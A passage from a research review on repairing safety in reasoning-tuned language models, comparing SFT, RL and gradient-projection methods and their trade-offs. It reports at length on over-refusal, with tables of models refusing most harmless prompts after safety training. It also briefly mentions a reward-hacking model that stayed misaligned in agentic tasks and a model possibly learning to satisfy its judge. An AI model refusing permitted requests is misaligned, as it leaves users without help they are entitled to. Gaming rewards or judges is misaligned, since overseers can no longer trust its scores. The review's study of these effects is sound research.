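The first row comes from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, and the last from Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*. By far the largest loss occurred at the highest learning rate, which *Safety Tax* also used. The model trained at that rate was also the only one in the table that started from an instruct model, so the two explanations can't be separated. Xie and colleagues also capped each response at 5,000 tokens, which could lower the scores of a model that reasons at length. These results therefore don't show that starting from an instruct checkpoint caused the large losses in the s1.1 models.

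Xie and colleagues propose another cause. Safety examples usually come from a different model, and training on unfamiliar text may pull the repaired model away from its own way of reasoning. To test this, they had s1.1-7B rewrite each example in its own words before training on it. Average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with the original DirectRefusal examples, but only to 48.7% with the rewritten ones. However, the unsafe rate on three sets of harmful requests was higher with the rewritten examples, at 3.7% compared with 0.5%.

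Accuracy rose steadily as more examples in a fixed set of 600 were rewritten. This is good evidence that the wording of the data matters, and it fits the earlier finding that RL, which trains on a model's own answers, causes less forgetting than SFT.

STAR-1 may also work so well on DeepSeek's distilled models because R1 wrote both the STAR-1 data and the data used to distill those models. Jia and colleagues tried STAR-1 on Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model with a different architecture. Granite's safety score on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the distilled 7B model. Granite started with a higher score, but the distilled model finished above it.

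### Ten examples or a thousand

Xie and colleagues also provide the best evidence on safety training with small amounts of data. They repaired s1.1-7B with 10 examples from each of three datasets and compared the results with those from about 1,000 examples. The unsafe rate is an average over three test sets, and over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Safety data | Examples | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal |
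|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7% | 0% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 10.7% | 48.2% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 0.5% | 50.2% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 1.8% | 69.8% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 11.6% | 56.2% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 1.6% | 18.8% |

Training s1.1-7B on ten STAR-1 examples lowered its unsafe rate almost as much as training it on a thousand. Xie and colleagues infer that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. The result may not carry over to models whose reasoning training started from a base model, because the model s1.1-7B was trained from could already refuse harmful requests. The same caveat applies to Yong and Bach's repair of s1.1-7B with 50 examples.

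The last column also makes the result less impressive, because with 10 STAR-1 examples the model refused 70% of harmless prompts. N(u) can therefore be very small if over-refusal doesn't count.

R1-ACT gave the best balance when Xie and colleagues used the full dataset. In its examples, the model first judges whether a request is harmful, and some of the requests are harmless ones that it should answer. The 10-example sample contained only harmful requests, and over-refusal tripled. But even after training on the full dataset, the model gave harmful answers to 40% of the BeaverTails requests, down from 55% before the repair, so its low unsafe rate depends on which test is used.

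### The price in over-refusal

The models that started from base models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues ran XSTest on all five distilled models before and after the RealSafe-R1 training. The table counts only full refusals.

| Distilled model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 18.0% → 72.0% | 35.5% → 85.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 8.4% → 88.8% | 35.5% → 98.0% |
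| Llama 8B | 6.8% → 35.6% | 24.5% → 87.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 4.8% → 23.6% | 24.5% → 87.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.8% → 18.8% | 26.5% → 81.0% |

Zhang and colleagues call this a slight increase in refusals of safe inputs, but that description is hard to accept for the smaller models. The gap between a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts shows how well it tells them apart. That gap shrank from 27 points in the original 7B model to 9 in the repaired one. It also shrank a little for the 1.5B model, but roughly tripled for the three larger models.

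DeepSeek made the 1.5B and 7B models from mathematics base models and the other three from general ones. Size can't easily explain the contrast between the 7B and 8B models, so the extra mathematical pretraining may have left the 7B model less able to judge requests. But the two models also come from different families, which could explain the difference instead.

All of the training prompts in RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 were harmful. To reduce over-refusal, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write variants of STAR-1's requests that looked dangerous but were harmless, and added up to 915 of them to the training set with helpful answers from R1. Averaged over two models, over-refusal fell from 31.1% to 21.9% and reasoning improved by about a point, but the unsafe rate rose from 6.0% to 9.7%. Reducing over-refusal this way therefore nearly doubles the number of training examples and reverses some of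 the safety gain.

*Safety Instincts* (2025) trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with RL on harmful prompts and stopped after 30 steps. More steps added little safety and increased the risk of over-refusal.

### Repair by reinforcement learning

RL needs prompts and a reward but no example answers, so it avoids the problem of unfamiliar text. Jia and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the STAR-1 prompts, with a general-purpose reward model scoring both the reasoning and the answer. They compared this with SFT on the full STAR-1 examples. An AIR-Bench score is the share of risky requests that a model refuses.

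| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AttaQ safety | AIR-Bench safety | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% | 49.7% |

RL did better on every measure, though only slightly on most. It also raised the AttaQ score of Qwen3-8B, a released model that can switch its reasoning on and off, from 0.73 to 0.81. SFT on SafeChain lowered the same model's score to 0.49, so poorly matched safety data can make a fairly safe model less safe. Jia and colleagues report no test of over-refusal, so some of RL's advantage could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

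Kim and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, briefly trained it with SFT on reasoning about 1,000 harmful prompts, and then ran GRPO. When all the RL prompts were harmful, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became short and the model refused even harmless requests. They fixed this by mixing in ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, with a separate reward for helpfulness. The resulting models balanced resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts better than models trained on the same prompts with SFT or DPO. Even with this mix, a larger share of harmful prompts made the models both safer and more likely to refuse.

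Sun and colleagues try to remove the safety tax within each update. Their method trains on safety and reasoning problems together and computes a gradient for each, g_s and g_r, which training subtracts from the weights. For a small learning rate η, the safety update costs the model about −η⟨g_s, g_r⟩ in reasoning performance. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the cost is negative and reasoning benefits. If they conflict, the method removes the conflicting part:

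g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

Suppose g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1, so at η = 0.01 the safety update would reduce the reasoning objective by about 0.01. The formula changes g_s to (0, 2), which still improves safety and has no immediate effect on reasoning. Ablating a refusal direction is the same operation applied to activations instead of gradients.

Sun and colleagues report better safety and less over-refusal than earlier methods on models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, without a loss of general reasoning. But the mathematical guarantee covers only small steps and the kinds of reasoning in the training mix. When safety and reasoning conflict severely, little of the safety gradient remains, so the method also favors reasoning problems that conflict least with safety. This selection could give too little protection to the abilities most at risk.

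In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) restored a model's safety with only 30 prompts, half of them harmless. Their method, ESPG, makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores the answers from each, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. A further term pulls the weights back towards their starting values. During training, they use a system prompt to instruct the model to refuse harmful requests, so that there are good answers to reward, but they leave this prompt out when testing the model.

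ESPG lowered the unsafe rate of VibeThinker-3B from 15.4% to 9.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 7.6 points for the drop. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. ESPG used 30 prompts, but it generated and graded 90,000 answers to them, so they are not comparable with 30 SFT examples.

The result also needs confirmation. Claude Opus 4.8 supplied both the training rewards and the test verdicts, so the model may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. The team ran the training only once, had checked earlier versions against the same test prompts, and did not test for over-refusal. It is also unclear whether VibeThinker was built from a base model or an instruct model. The paper names Qwen2.5-3B as the parent and describes it in one place as instruction-tuned, but doesn't establish which version VibeThinker's developers used.

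### Safety training last, or at both ends

OpenAI's deliberative alignment is the best-known pipeline that puts safety training last. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model without safety data, then uses SFT and RL to teach it to reason through written safety policies before it answers. STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 adapt this idea. DeepSeek also applied R1's harmlessness rewards at the end of training.

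Two arguments for doing safety training last are that no later reasoning training can weaken its effect and that the model can use its reasoning. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from STAR-1's examples, the 7B distilled model's unsafe rate after training was 20.8%, compared with 6.7% when the reasoning was kept. For the 7B instruct model, removing the reasoning lowered the rate from 6.2% to 2.5%. Safety data that suit a model already trained to reason are therefore not the best data for a chat model that has not been.

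The argument for also doing safety training before RL is that it leaves less to repair afterwards and offers some protection while RL is running. Latif and colleagues provide evidence on the first point. They tested the 7B Olmo 3 checkpoints on two sets of harmful requests, taking one answer per prompt and using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe |
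|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Mathematics RL left the base model's unsafe rate roughly unchanged. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rates of other RL-Zero versions ranged from 10.3% for instruction following to 55.7% for general chat, so the result depends heavily on the training tasks. The Think model, which had safety data in SFT and DPO, was far safer after RL than the mathematics version and kept most of the effect of its early safety training. However, the Instruct model's unsafe rate on AILuminate doubled between SFT and the end of RL, which is a reason to add some safety training afterwards. The branches used different data throughout, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the early safety examples.

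Having safety training in place during RL matters most when the reward is flawed. In the o3-mini experiment, models that already had safety training showed less misalignment. Anthropic found that chat-based safety training after RL left its reward-hacking model misaligned in agentic tasks. Safety training after RL fixes the behavior that its examples cover, but a developer may not know which other behavior needs fixing.

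Safety training after reinforcement learning therefore looks necessary from either start, and it can be enough on its own for direct harmful requests. Adding a round before reinforcement learning is worthwhile mainly when the rewards could teach the model something harmful. It is still unknown whether this early round also reduces the number of safety examples needed afterwards, because the models whose safety was restored with very few examples all started from an instruct checkpoint or have an unclear starting point. An instruct model has already had the early round, but a developer starting from a base model has to build it. The Olmo team used about 90,000 safety prompts for this in SFT alone, 90 times as many as STAR-1.
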